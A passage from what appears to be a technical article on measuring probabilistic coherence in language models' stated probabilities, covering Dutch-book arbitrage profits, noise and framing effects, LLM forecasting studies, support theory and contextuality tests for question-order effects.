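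A gap shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Each model's direct answer was less accurate, on average, on items with larger gaps, partly because two numbers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Potash reconstructed probabilities from a model's other answers, and these were closer to the truth than its direct answers in 39 to 49% of cases. Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, found the opposite tendency when models imitated the opinions of a population. Estimates built from small subgroups often matched data from real people better than direct estimates for the whole population. In Joy's study, rebuilding the answers from broad categories lowered Jev's accuracy by up to 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by up to 21.3.

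### Rounding and random noise

A positive profit can come from rounding rather than from a fault in the model's judgment, because rounding coherent probabilities may make them slightly incoherent. Rounding to a whole percentage point moves each probability by at most 0.005, so the stated probabilities are within 0.005 of a coherent set and, by the dual, the profit cannot exceed 0.005. With four decimals, as in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, the limit is 0.00005. If a model answers only in multiples of 5%, rounding alone can produce a profit of 0.025.

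Random variation can add much more. Suppose a model's answers to A and "not A" average exactly 60% and 40%, but each answer has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The sum then has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points and misses 100% by 5.6 points on average, which gives an average profit of 0.028. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel, because the bettor takes the other side. Averaging 50 answers to each question before looking for a sure loss reduces the average profit to 0.004. A profit of 0.035 would therefore be unremarkable if the numbers in the first table were single answers with this much noise, but strong evidence of incoherence if they were averages of 50.

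Both ways of calculating the profit are legitimate. The average profit from single sets of answers shows the loss a customer who asks each question once is exposed to, including the effect of noise. The profit from averaged answers shows whether the answers are incoherent apart from the noise.

With more than two or three questions, it is easiest to estimate the effect of noise by resampling. If the model answered each question n times in separate sessions, the tester can proceed as follows:

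1. Average the answers to each question, solve the program, and keep the nearest coherent set.
2. Subtract each question's average from its n answers, and multiply the deviations by √(n/(n − 1)), since deviations from a sample's own average slightly understate the true spread.
3. For each question, draw n of its deviations at random, with repeats allowed. Add their average to the coherent number from step 1, and keep the result between 0 and 1.
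4. Solve the program for these artificial answers and record the profit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times.

The recorded profits are those that a coherent model with the same noise would produce. If the real profit is higher than 99% of them, noise is an unlikely explanation. To test single answers instead of averages, the tester draws one deviation per question in step 3 and rounds the result as the model does. The tester then compares the recorded profits with the average profit from single sets of real answers. If the model gave all the answers in one reply, their errors may be related, so the tester should draw the deviations for a whole reply together.

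Two repeats are enough for a rough estimate in the case of complements. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice. If s and s′ are the two answers to "X", and n and n′ the two answers to "not X", the noise floor is the average of

|(s − s′) + (n − n′)|/√2.

Any steady incoherence cancels out in the differences, and dividing by √2 corrects for the greater variation of a difference between two noisy answers than of a single answer. The result was 0.013, about a fifth of the actual discrepancy of 0.064, so most of Jev's incoherence was not noise.

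Repeating the same wording cannot reveal faults that come from the wording itself. Potash asked some of the questions in three equivalent wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". For each item i, this gives three gaps rᵢₖ with an average r̄ᵢ. If σ² is the typical variance of the gaps across wordings, the part that persists is

persistent gap = √(average of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3),

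or 0 if the expression under the root is negative. The subtraction is needed because some noise survives in an average of three. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but the persistent gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM. (The persistent gap is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the plain average.) The 95% interval for Gemini ran from 0.10 to 0.40, and the one for GLM from 0 to 0.25. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence, while Gemini's would largely remain.

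## Separating a framing shift from incoherence in stated probabilities

When a tester has asked the same questions in several frames, a sure loss can arise because the answers within one frame are incoherent, or because the answers are coherent within each frame but differ between frames. The tester can distinguish these cases by running the linear program on each frame separately and then on all the frames together.

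### Three numbers

Let pᵢₖ be the model's average probability for event i in frame k. The tester calculates:

- W, the *within-frame profit*: the largest arbitrage profit that a bettor can make at the prices from a single frame.
- G, the *gap*: the largest difference between two frames in the probability of the same event.
- C, the *cross-frame profit*: the arbitrage profit of a bettor who may trade at the prices from every frame.

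The program for C has one row for each event in each frame. All the rows for one event contain the same ones and zeros, because the same facts settle the bet whichever frame the price came from. By the dual,

C = min over π of [max over i and k of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢₖ|],

so C is the distance from the answers in all the frames to the nearest single set of coherent probabilities.

C is at least as large as W, because a bettor who can trade in every frame can still place all the bets in one of them. C is also at least half of G, because the bettor can take the event with the largest gap between its lowest price l and its highest price h, buy half a ticket at l, and sell half a ticket at h. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bettor keeps (h − l)/2, which is G/2, on a total stake of 1.

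With exactly two frames, C also has an upper limit, C ≤ W + G/2. Averaging the coherent sets nearest to each frame's answers gives another coherent set, because a mixture of two joint distributions is a joint distribution. For each question, this set's probability is within W of the average of the model's two answers, and each answer is at most G/2 from that average. If both frames are coherent, W is 0 and C is exactly G/2.

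A third frame can increase the model's loss. Suppose three teams are in a tournament and one of them must win. A model gives 0.6 to whichever team the heading names and 0.2 to each of the others. Its answers are coherent under each heading, and the gap between headings is 0.4. A bettor can open a session under each heading, sell the model a ticket on the named team for 0.60 each time, collect 1.80 in total, and pay out 1 on the winning ticket. The bettor gains 0.80 on three tickets, or 0.267 per unit staked, which is more than half the gap.

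| Within-frame profit | Gap | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in every frame | Positive | A pure framing shift |
| The same in every frame | Zero | Incoherence that does not depend on the frame |
| Higher in some frames than in the plain one | Positive | The framing itself creates incoherence |

Noise inflates all three numbers. To check W, the tester can apply the single-panel resampling procedure to one frame at a time. For G, the tester can shuffle the frame labels among the answers to each question and recalculate the gap, repeating this a few thousand times. If the frames made no difference, the real gap should be similar in size to the shuffled ones.

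### A shift and a pull

Suppose that a model gives these probabilities in three frames:

| Frame | Rain | No rain | Sum | Profit within the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pulled | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.04 | 0.02 |

The plain and shifted frames are each coherent, but their probabilities of rain differ by 0.10, so this is a pure framing shift. A bettor who buys a rain ticket from the model at 0.60 in one session and sells it back at 0.70 in another gains 0.10 on two tickets, a cross-frame profit of 0.05 per ticket.

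In the pulled frame, the prompt mentions the number 70%, and the model moves each answer a tenth of the way towards it. Rain goes from 0.60 to 0.61 and no rain from 0.40 to 0.43. The answers differ between frames by at most 0.03, but a bettor can sell the model both tickets in the pulled frame for 1.04 and pay out 1, for a profit of 0.04, or 0.02 per unit staked. Trading in the plain frame as well would not increase the profit per unit.

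A customer who always uses one frame can suffer a sure loss from the pull but not from the shift, even though the shift's gap is more than three times as large.

The difference is what the answers move towards. If they all move the same fraction of the way towards another coherent set, they stay coherent, because a mixture of two coherent sets is coherent. The shifted answers could have arisen this way, for example by moving a quarter of the way from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 1 and 0. A pull towards 0.7 instead moves the answers for rain and no rain towards the same number, and giving 0.7 to both is incoherent.

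### Why finer outcomes make a pull worse

Suppose that a model divides the possibilities into n exclusive outcomes and moves each probability a fraction w of the way towards a constant c. The original probabilities add up to 1, so the new ones add up to

(1 − w) + wnc.

A coherent mixture would add a total of w to the first term, but the pull adds wc for every outcome. The error is therefore w(nc − 1), up or down, and spreading it over n tickets gives a profit of

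w × |c − 1/n|.

For a pull of one tenth towards 0.7:

| Outcomes | Sum of the probabilities | Loss on one ticket for each outcome | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 7.90 | 6.90 | 0.069 |

The loss on a full set of tickets grows without limit, while the profit per unit staked levels off at wc, here 0.07. If the constant c is below one half, the error shrinks as the number of outcomes n increases, reaches zero at n = 1/c, and then grows. For example, with a pull of one tenth towards 0.25, the probabilities of two outcomes add up to 0.95, those of four add up to exactly 1, and those of ten add up to 1.15. Whatever the constant, the pull can be detected if the outcomes are divided finely enough, so a panel designed to detect it should include several narrow outcomes as well as an event and its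 complement.

### Share prices and irrelevant notes

Andrews and Sarkar's experiment shows how strongly the text around a question can affect the within-frame profit. They drew 50 trading dates from the last months of 2025 and two shares for each date, making 100 "stock-days". The prompt listed a share's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company and asked for the probability of one event on the next trading day. They divided returns into four ranges and used every combination of ranges except none and all, which gives 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session, and the fifteen models gave 365,100 answers in total.

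Most of the work used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released shortly before the first of these dates, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training. Its average profit was 0.0021, with a 95% interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027, and the profit reached 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. This incoherence is small, since on average a coherent set of probabilities lay within about a fifth of a percentage point of every answer.

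Other models did far worse. The profit for Mistral Small 3.2 was 0.1994, almost a hundred times as high, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were usually also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score.

Questions that linked two shares or two days increased the profit. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about the joint movement of two shares to the 28 about each share alone, the average profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events would likely raise the profit anyway, so they also compared sets of eight events. In the linked sets, four joint events added up to one of the single-share events, while the dispersed sets spread the joint events so that no such sum existed. The profit was 0.0010 higher in the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher when the links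 ran between two days instead of two shares. A linked set has one more equation to satisfy, so it can reveal errors that a dispersed set would miss. The higher profit therefore doesn't mean that the model answered linked questions less carefully.

The remaining comparisons kept the 14 events for one share and changed the way of asking:

| Change | Effect on the profit | New information about the share? |
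|---|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Fell | No, the model could count them itself |
| Add a forecasting procedure that starts from those counts | Rose a lot | No |
| Name the company | Rose slightly | Yes |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Rose a lot | Yes |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Fell | No |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Rose | No |
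| Ask about all 14 events together | Fell almost to zero | No |
| Average up to five answers before looking for bets | Fell slightly | No |

The headline should change the model's forecasts, perhaps by a lot, so a difference between the answers with and without it would not be a fault. But the higher profit is a fault, because the same headline appeared with all 14 questions, and someone who has read the news should still have coherent opinions. The model seems to have worked out the headline's implications separately for each question and reached inconsistent answers.

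Averaging helped little because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, so noise was not the main source of its incoherence in the plain frame. The near-perfect result for the full panel matches what Filbry and colleagues found in single chats. It does not show whether the panel's probabilities agree with the ones the model gives separately, or which are better.

In the last comparison, the prompt included one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast. Six of the notes raised the profit significantly, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. The two most damaging were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a note that included "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The other four mentioned fear, a savings investment, a phone battery at 70% and a morning coffee. The seventh note, about a love of gambling, was not listed among the significant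 increases.

The gut-feeling note is more relevant than it seems. "The probability" refers to whichever event the prompt asks about, so over the 14 sessions the requester gives 70% to every event and also to its complement. A model could reasonably give this opinion a little weight in each session, but its answers would then no longer be coherent across sessions. If the answers were coherent before, moving each one a fraction w of the way towards 0.7 produces a profit of 0.45w on this panel. A w of less than 0.05 would therefore be enough to produce ten times the baseline profit, and no answer would move by more than about 3 percentage points.

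The phone battery note is a better control because it contains the same number but makes no claim about the share. The coffee note is better still because it contains no number, so it could hardly have pulled the answers towards a particular number, yet the profit rose. The extra sentence most likely changed the answers to different questions in unrelated ways.

These results show that framing can create incoherence, but not how large the framing shifts were. Andrews and Sarkar report the profit within each version of the prompt, which corresponds to W, but not the gap or the cross-frame profit. If the optimistic note had led the model to move 10 points of probability from falls to rises while keeping its answers coherent, the reported profit would not have changed. They also calculated each note's profit from a single set of answers, so a note could have raised the profit partly by making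 the answers more variable. Averaging repeated answers under each note would show whether it did.

The prompt comparisons also involve only one model and one kind of forecast. A useful follow-up would repeat the notes with all 14 questions in one reply. If the profit stays near zero even with the optimistic note, any remaining gap from the plain panel would be almost entirely a framing shift.

### Descriptions and support

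Psychologists found both patterns in people long before anyone tested language models. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. In their theory, each description has a certain support s, which reflects the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of hypothesis H against alternative A is

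s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

Suppose three equally matched horses are racing and one must win. Each named horse has a support of 1, while "one of the other horses" has a support of 1.5, less than the 2 that naming both would give. Someone who compares the first horse with "one of the other horses" will give it 1/2.5, or 0.40, and the others 0.60. If the question names the other two horses, the first gets 1/3 and the others 2/3. Each pair of answers adds up to 1, so the change of description has only shifted the first horse's probability, by about 0.07. But if the person compares each horse in turn with "one of the other horses", all three get 0.40. These answers add up to 1.20, which implies a sure loss even though the form of the question stayed the same.

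Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. Spelling out the parts of a hypothesis raised its judged probability, and spelling out the alternative lowered it. The judged probabilities of two complementary hypotheses added up to 1, but those of an event's parts tended to add up to more than that of the whole event. This excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies. In a later experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky, people gave a higher probability to a trial ending in "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to it not ending in a guilty verdict.

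Spelling out the parts of a category can raise its stated probability, lower it or leave it unchanged. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found no effect when they listed typical examples, and a lower probability when they listed atypical ones. They concluded that support theory as it stood could not explain this. A tester who uses such descriptions as frames should look for shifts in both directions.

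Language models often fail even where Tversky and Koehler found people to be coherent. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, described 60 situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, in a separate query, the probability of failure. Their measure is

skew = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)].

The skew was positive (labeled optimistic) for 14 of the models, with averages from 4.2 to 16.6 points, and negative only for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

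The name is misleading, because the formula is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which measures incoherence between an event and its complement. Swapping success and failure leaves the result unchanged, so the score doesn't show whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic. A model that always gave success 80% and failure 20% would score zero despite its optimism, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 13.1 by giving success an average of about 57% and failure about 56%. Cho and Koshiyama describe that model's answers as inflation on both sides. A skew of 10 points in either direction is a sure loss of 0.05.

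Cho and Koshiyama found zero skew on 15 control questions where the prompt stated the probability, so the fault appeared only when the models had to estimate it. They also compared versions of the same model before and after its training as a chat assistant. The sum of the two answers fell after this training in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models.

### Telling framing from information

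Cho and Koshiyama also added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to each situation. Answers to the two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of this difference could be a sensible response to evidence, although they treat it as an effect of framing. In one example, the favourable sentence says that a company's founder has ten years of experience in the industry, and the unfavourable one says that the founder has never run a startup. Changing "a person" in the description to "you" or "a close friend" is much closer to a true change of frame, and it moved the answers by less than 2 points.

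The estimates moved a long way, but the sentences did not change the direction of the skew. GPT-5.4's two answers still added up to more than 100, and Claude Sonnet's still added up to less. A large shift in a model's estimates can leave its incoherence much the same.

The surest way to keep a note from carrying information is to choose it by coin flip and tell the model so. When a coin can't choose the note, the law of total probability provides a partial check, because the original probability must lie between the probability given what the note reports and the probability given the opposite. If the probability of a fall in the share price rose both when the note said the requester had drunk coffee and when it said the requester had not, the model could not be treating the coffee as evidence. The added sentences pass this check, since the favourable ones raised the estimates by 13 to 15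 points and the unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10.

The tester can also ask the model, in separate sessions, how likely the note would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Suppose the model gives rain a probability of 0.6, and gives the note a probability of 0.6 before a wet day and 0.4 before a dry one. The note should then raise the odds of rain from 1.5 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69, so an answer of 0.70 with the note would almost exactly match what the model's other answers imply. If the model gives the note the same probability either way, the note doesn't justify a move from 0.6 to 0.7. These answers may be unreliable too, so the check is better for flagging possible incoherence than for proving it.

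The pulled answers of 0.61 and 0.43 add up to 1.04, which no information can justify. Whatever a note reveals about the weather, the model's probabilities of rain and no rain should add up to 1 after it reads the note. The within-frame profit is therefore evidence of a fault even when the tester cannot tell whether the note was relevant, provided that every question came with the same note and that the note meant the same thing each time. The gut-feeling note did not mean the same thing each time. The gap and the cross-frame profit are harder to interpret because they are evidence of a fault only if the frames carry the same information.

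Another test states the probability in the prompt and checks whether the framing changes the model's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same chances to seven models as either gains or losses. Risk scores were higher with the loss wording, and the difference was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%. Changing the frame also altered the answers much more than repeating the same prompt did. Such a model might still pass every test of its stated probabilities, because the wording affects its advice but may not affect its probability estimates.

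### Whether a pure shift is irrational

Suppose a coin flip has chosen the heading, and a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 under RAIN and 0.6 under DRY. Its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1 under each heading. There is still a good case for calling its answers incoherent, because a bettor can open two sessions, buy a bet on rain at 0.6 in one and sell the same bet at 0.7 in the other for a sure profit. Neither reading of verifiability removes this objection, because the weather record will settle both bets.

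The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ramsey's remark that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, their choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered" to them, which he called absurd. Brad Armendt developed this idea in 1993, describing the fault behind a Dutch book as "divided-mind" inconsistency, in which a person values the same option in two ways. Susan Vineberg has objected that some incoherent people don't do this, such as someone who is equally confident of every statement. Her objection is fair against Armendt's account of incoherence in general, but it doesn't apply to a model whose probabilities shift with the framing. Such a model gives the same ticket two prices, which is the plainest example of a divided mind.

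A person who says 0.6 on Monday and 0.7 on Tuesday can reply that they revised their opinion, which de Finetti allowed. This defence does not easily apply to a language model, because the tester can run both sessions at the same moment, and the next session under DRY will produce 0.6 again.

A better defence is that two questions may differ when they describe the same thing differently. *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (Mahtani, 2024) gives the example of Tom, who is confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubts that Eric Blair is one. Tom doesn't know that they are the same man. Suppose his probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. A bettor sells Tom a ticket for 0.90 that pays 1 if Orwell is a writer, and buys one from him for 0.20 that pays 1 if Blair is. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.70. But as far as Tom knows, Orwell and Blair could be two men, and only Orwell a writer. In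 that case the bettor would pay out 1 and lose 0.30.

Whether Tom faces a sure loss depends on which possibilities count, as *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* shows. If the bets only have to lose in every world that is really possible, Tom faces a sure loss, because Orwell is Blair in all of them. If they have to lose in every world that Tom cannot rule out, he does not. Richard Pettigrew prefers the second standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* argues that choosing a standard because it gives the verdict one already favours begs the question, and concludes that no Dutch book theorem can justify a principle of rationality. List (2024), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, is less pessimistic and sketches a way to represent beliefs like Tom's as coherent.

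For a tester, this is a dispute about which atoms to include. Let A₁ and A₂ be the event under its two descriptions. If the table has an atom in which A₁ is true and A₂ is false, different probabilities can be coherent, but only up to a point:

P(A₁) − P(A₂) ≤ P(A₁ and not A₂).

Tom's numbers are coherent only if he gives a probability of at least 0.7 to Orwell being a writer and Blair not. The defence therefore requires a probability that the tester can check. In the earlier example, the model gave 0.70 to courts "blocking" a restriction and 0.60 to courts "striking it down". If it puts the probability that they block it without striking it down at 0.15, the gap of 0.10 is acceptable. If it puts that probability at 0.02, a bettor can buy tickets on "strike down" and "block without striking down" for a total of 0.62, sell one on "block" for 0.70, and gain at least 0.08.

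The framing-shift defence fails completely for the RAIN and DRY headings. The question has the same wording and names the same weather station under both, so the answer must be the same whatever the weather. If the two stated probabilities still differ after allowing for noise, anyone who had to honour both as betting prices would be certain to lose money.

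## Testing yes-or-no answers across contexts

A tester who samples yes-or-no answers learns how often each combination of answers occurs within each context, but has no prices to bet against. If the answer to a question is treated as a separate variable in each context, a joint distribution covering all the contexts always exists, so the test needs a limit on how much the answers to the same question may differ between contexts.

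In their theory of Contextuality-by-Default, Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala ask whether the copies of an answer in different contexts could agree as often as their separate frequencies allow.

### Copies and couplings

Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, introduce the theory with three questions: "Do you like chocolate?", "Are you afraid of pain?" and "Do you see your dentist regularly?" Three groups of people each answer two of them. People may say yes to chocolate more often alongside the question about pain, which makes chocolate sound comforting, than alongside the one about dentists. The theory therefore gives each question a separate variable in each context:

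| Context | Chocolate | Pain | Dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C₁ | P₁ | |
| 2 | | P₂ | D₂ |
| 3 | C₃ | | D₃ |

The data give a joint distribution for each row. The two variables in a column come from different people, so the data don't show how often they agree. The test has three steps:

1. For each column on its own, work out the highest probability with which the two copies could agree. If "yes" has probability p in one context and p′ in the other, this is 1 − |p − p′|. With 0.7 and 0.6, for example, both copies can be "yes" at most 0.6 of the time and both "no" at most 0.3, so they can agree at most 0.9 of the time.
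2. Look for a coupling, which is a joint distribution for all six variables that keeps the observed distribution of every row. The coupling must also make the copies in every column agree with the probability from step 1.
3. If there is such a coupling, the answers are non-contextual. If there is none, they are contextual.

Step 2 is a linear program with 64 unknowns, one for each combination of six yes-or-no answers.

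One can check smaller cases by hand. In one version of an example from Basieva and colleagues, people answer two questions, A and B, in two contexts. In context 1, half the people say yes to both questions and half say no to both. In context 2, three quarters say yes to A, half say yes to B, and the two answers are independent. Taken separately, the copies of B could always agree, and the copies of A could agree three quarters of the time. But if the copies of B always agree, A in context 1 equals B in both contexts, and B in context 2 agrees with A in context 2 only half the time. The copies of A then also agree only half the time, so no coupling achieves both rates of agreement.

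In this example, the rise from 1/2 to 3/4 in the "yes" rate for A is a direct influence, meaning a change in the marginal distribution of answers to one question. In this theory, "contextuality" means only a mismatch larger than direct influences can explain.

### The criterion for a cycle

If the questions form a cycle, with each question appearing in exactly two contexts and each context containing two questions, a formula replaces the linear program. Code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and write E for an average. The correlation in a context is the average product of its two answers, which equals the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ. For n questions, define:

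S_odd = the largest value of ±E₁₂ ± E₂₃ ± … ± Eₙ₁ with an odd number of minus signs,

Δ = the sum, over all n questions, of |average answer in one context − average answer in the other|.

The answers are non-contextual if and only if

S_odd ≤ n − 2 + Δ.

One half of this theorem has a short proof. If a coupling gives every question the same answer in both its contexts, then multiplying the products x₁x₂, x₂x₃, …, xₙx₁ together gives +1, because every answer appears twice. An even number of the products must therefore be −1, so a signed sum of them with an odd number of minus signs cannot have all its terms equal to +1, and is at most n − 2. If the copies of some question differ, the sum may be 2 larger, reaching n. In the coupling from step 2, the copies of a question differ with probability equal to half the change in its average answer, so differing copies add at most Δ to the sum on average.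 Kujala and Dzhafarov proved the other half, that a suitable coupling exists whenever the inequality holds.

The onlooker's numbers for the three boxes show how the criterion works if we now read them as answer frequencies. A model answers "Is this box full?" for two of the three boxes in each reply, and its two answers differ in 80% of replies. Each correlation is again −0.6, so S_odd is 1.8, with all three signs negative. The verdict depends on how much the "yes" rate for each box changes between its two contexts:

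| "Yes" rates for each box | S_odd | Δ | Bound (1 + Δ) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 | Contextual |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Contextual |
| 0.575 and 0.425 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | Non-contextual |

In the last row, the average answer for each box is 0.15 in one context and −0.15 in the other, a change of 0.3, so the three changes total 0.9. The same result follows from counting. With fixed answers, the two answers can differ in at most two of the three pairs, but here they differ in 2.4 pairs on average. They must therefore differ in all three pairs at least 40% of the time, and whenever they do, at least one box must have different answers in its two contexts. The changes in the "yes" rates require each box to have different answers 15% of the time. If no two boxes do so at the same time, this happens for some box 45% of the time, which is more than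 the 40% needed.

A larger change in the "yes" rates makes the test easier to pass. A model whose answers depend heavily on the neighbouring question may be non-contextual only because Δ is large. A tester should therefore report S_odd and Δ separately, along with the verdict.

Sampling noise makes the test more lenient too. Even if the true "yes" rates are exactly 0.5 in every context, the observed rates will differ by chance, and Δ sums their absolute differences. For three questions, chance alone adds about 0.17 to Δ with 400 replies per context and about 0.48 with 50. To measure the uncertainty, the tester can repeatedly resample each context's replies with replacement and recalculate S_odd − (n − 2) − Δ each time.

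### Clinton and Gore

The smallest possible cycle has two questions, A and B, which people answer in two orders. Here n − 2 is 0, and S_odd is the difference between the two correlations. If M is the probability that the two answers disagree, the correlation is 1 − 2M. The average of a ±1 answer also changes by twice as much as its "yes" rate. Dividing everything by two gives

|M when A comes first − M when B comes first| ≤ |change in the "yes" rate for A| + |change in the "yes" rate for B|.

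Kang (2026) states in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that the answers are contextual only if changing the question order changes the disagreement rate by more than the two order effects combined.

The best-known example is a Gallup poll from September 1997. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, describe how half of the 1,002 respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, and the other half answered in the opposite order. Clinton's rating was 50% when his name came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's fell from 68% to 60%. The joint answers, which one can work out from the averages and correlations that Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, published, were:

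| Honest and trustworthy? | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.490 | 0.562 |
| Only Clinton | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Only Gore | 0.177 | 0.199 |
| Neither | 0.289 | 0.213 |
| Total for Clinton | 0.535 | 0.588 |
| Total for Gore | 0.667 | 0.762 |
| Answers disagree | 0.221 | 0.225 |

(The totals are higher than Gallup's percentages, probably because they leave out people who gave no opinion.)

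The order effects are 0.053 for Clinton and 0.095 for Gore, or 0.148 together. The disagreement rates differ by about 0.003, far less than 0.148, so the answers are clearly non-contextual. The order influenced respondents, but the changes in the two ratings are more than enough to account for everything in the table.

Dzhafarov and colleagues checked 73 pairs of questions, mostly from national polls, and 67 satisfied the criterion. In five of the other six, the disagreement rates in the two orders did not differ significantly. The sixth had a p-value of 0.008, but with 73 tests there is about an even chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.01 by luck.

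### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer predicted that the two answers should disagree equally often whichever question comes first, as they nearly did in the Clinton and Gore poll. They called this the QQ equality, for "quantum question". *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) reports strong support for it from 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments. The equality can hold even when question order changes the "yes" rates. In the poll, the share of people who called both men honest was 0.073 higher when Gore came first, and the share who called neither honest was 0.076 lower, so the changes almost cancelled out.

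The prediction comes from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory but doesn't assume that brains are quantum devices. The model represents a person's state of belief as an arrow of length 1, and "yes" and "no" to a question as perpendicular directions. Answering projects the arrow onto one of these directions, and the squared length of the projection is the probability of that answer. The arrow points in this new direction when the next question is asked. In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the "yes" directions for Clinton and Gore are 45° apart. Whatever the person answers first, the second answer matches it with probability cos² 45° = 0.5. The angle is the same whichever question comes first, so the disagreement rate is also the same.

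The general proof is nearly as short. Let P and Q be the projections for "yes" to A and B, and let I be the operation that leaves the arrow unchanged. If A comes first, the probability that the answers agree depends on

PQP + (I − P)(I − Q)(I − P) = I − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the order makes no difference.

The QQ equality is a precise prediction with no adjustable numbers, and an impressive number of polls fit it, but an entirely classical mechanism can also produce it. Suppose people repeat their first answer half the time, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If 50% would call Clinton honest and 70% would call Gore honest when asked first, then 60% would call each man honest when asked about him second. The two answers disagree 25% of the time in either order. Kang proves that the equality holds for any pair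 of initial rates and any probability of repeating, as long as that probability is the same for both orders and both answers.

This simple mechanism has problems as an account of how people answer. It predicts that order effects will be proportional to the difference between the initial rates, but Kang notes that the supporting material for Wang and colleagues' study reports almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.04). Other classical explanations are available. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* presents a class of repeat-choice models in response to Wang and colleagues. In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts derive the equality from classical probability with random noise, if the first question can prime the second.

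Costello and Watts also identify a difficulty for the quantum model. From people's stated probabilities, they calculate P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) and the matching expression for B, both of which should be zero under probability theory. In the quantum model, at least one of the two must be zero for any given order of considering A and B, but in three groups of participants the averages were 0.25, 0.28 and 0.38 for A and 0.24, 0.20 and 0.43 for B.

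Satisfying the QQ equality is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism. A violation would not rule out a quantum model either, because, as Kang notes, more general quantum measurements can break the equality. If the disagreement rates are equal, as the QQ equality requires, the left side of the context test's criterion is zero and the answers must be non-contextual. A successful quantum model of question order thus predicts that the test will find no contextuality.

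A violation of the equality doesn't imply contextuality. The one clear violation among the 73 question pairs was about whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should enter the Hall of Fame. The disagreement rates differed significantly between the two orders, but the order effects were large enough to account for the difference.

### Experiments with people

Several researchers looked for contextuality in human answers before 2017, and some believed they had found it. In an experiment by Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo, 81 people chose between two animals and between two animal sounds. S_odd was 2.42, above the limit of 2 that applies to four questions when the choices do not depend on the context. That limit did not apply here, because people chose the tiger over the cat 86% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, and only 23% of the time when they were snorting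 and meowing. Dzhafarov and colleagues calculated the equivalent of Δ = 3.78, which raises the limit to 5.78, so a value of 2.42 does not show contextuality. They also found none in studies of ambiguous word pairs, a visual illusion and the matching of shapes, and suggested that human behaviour might never be contextual.

Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, refuted that suggestion with an experiment they designed to make S_odd as large as possible. They told people about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story: Gerda is beautiful and kind, the troll unattractive and evil, the Snow Queen beautiful and evil, and the old Finn woman unattractive and kind. Each of the 1,799 respondents chose one of two characters and one of two characteristics, and the choices had to match the story:

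| Choice of character | Choice of characteristic | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gerda or troll | Beautiful or unattractive | Gerda, beautiful; troll, unattractive |
| Gerda or troll | Kind or evil | Gerda, kind; troll, evil |
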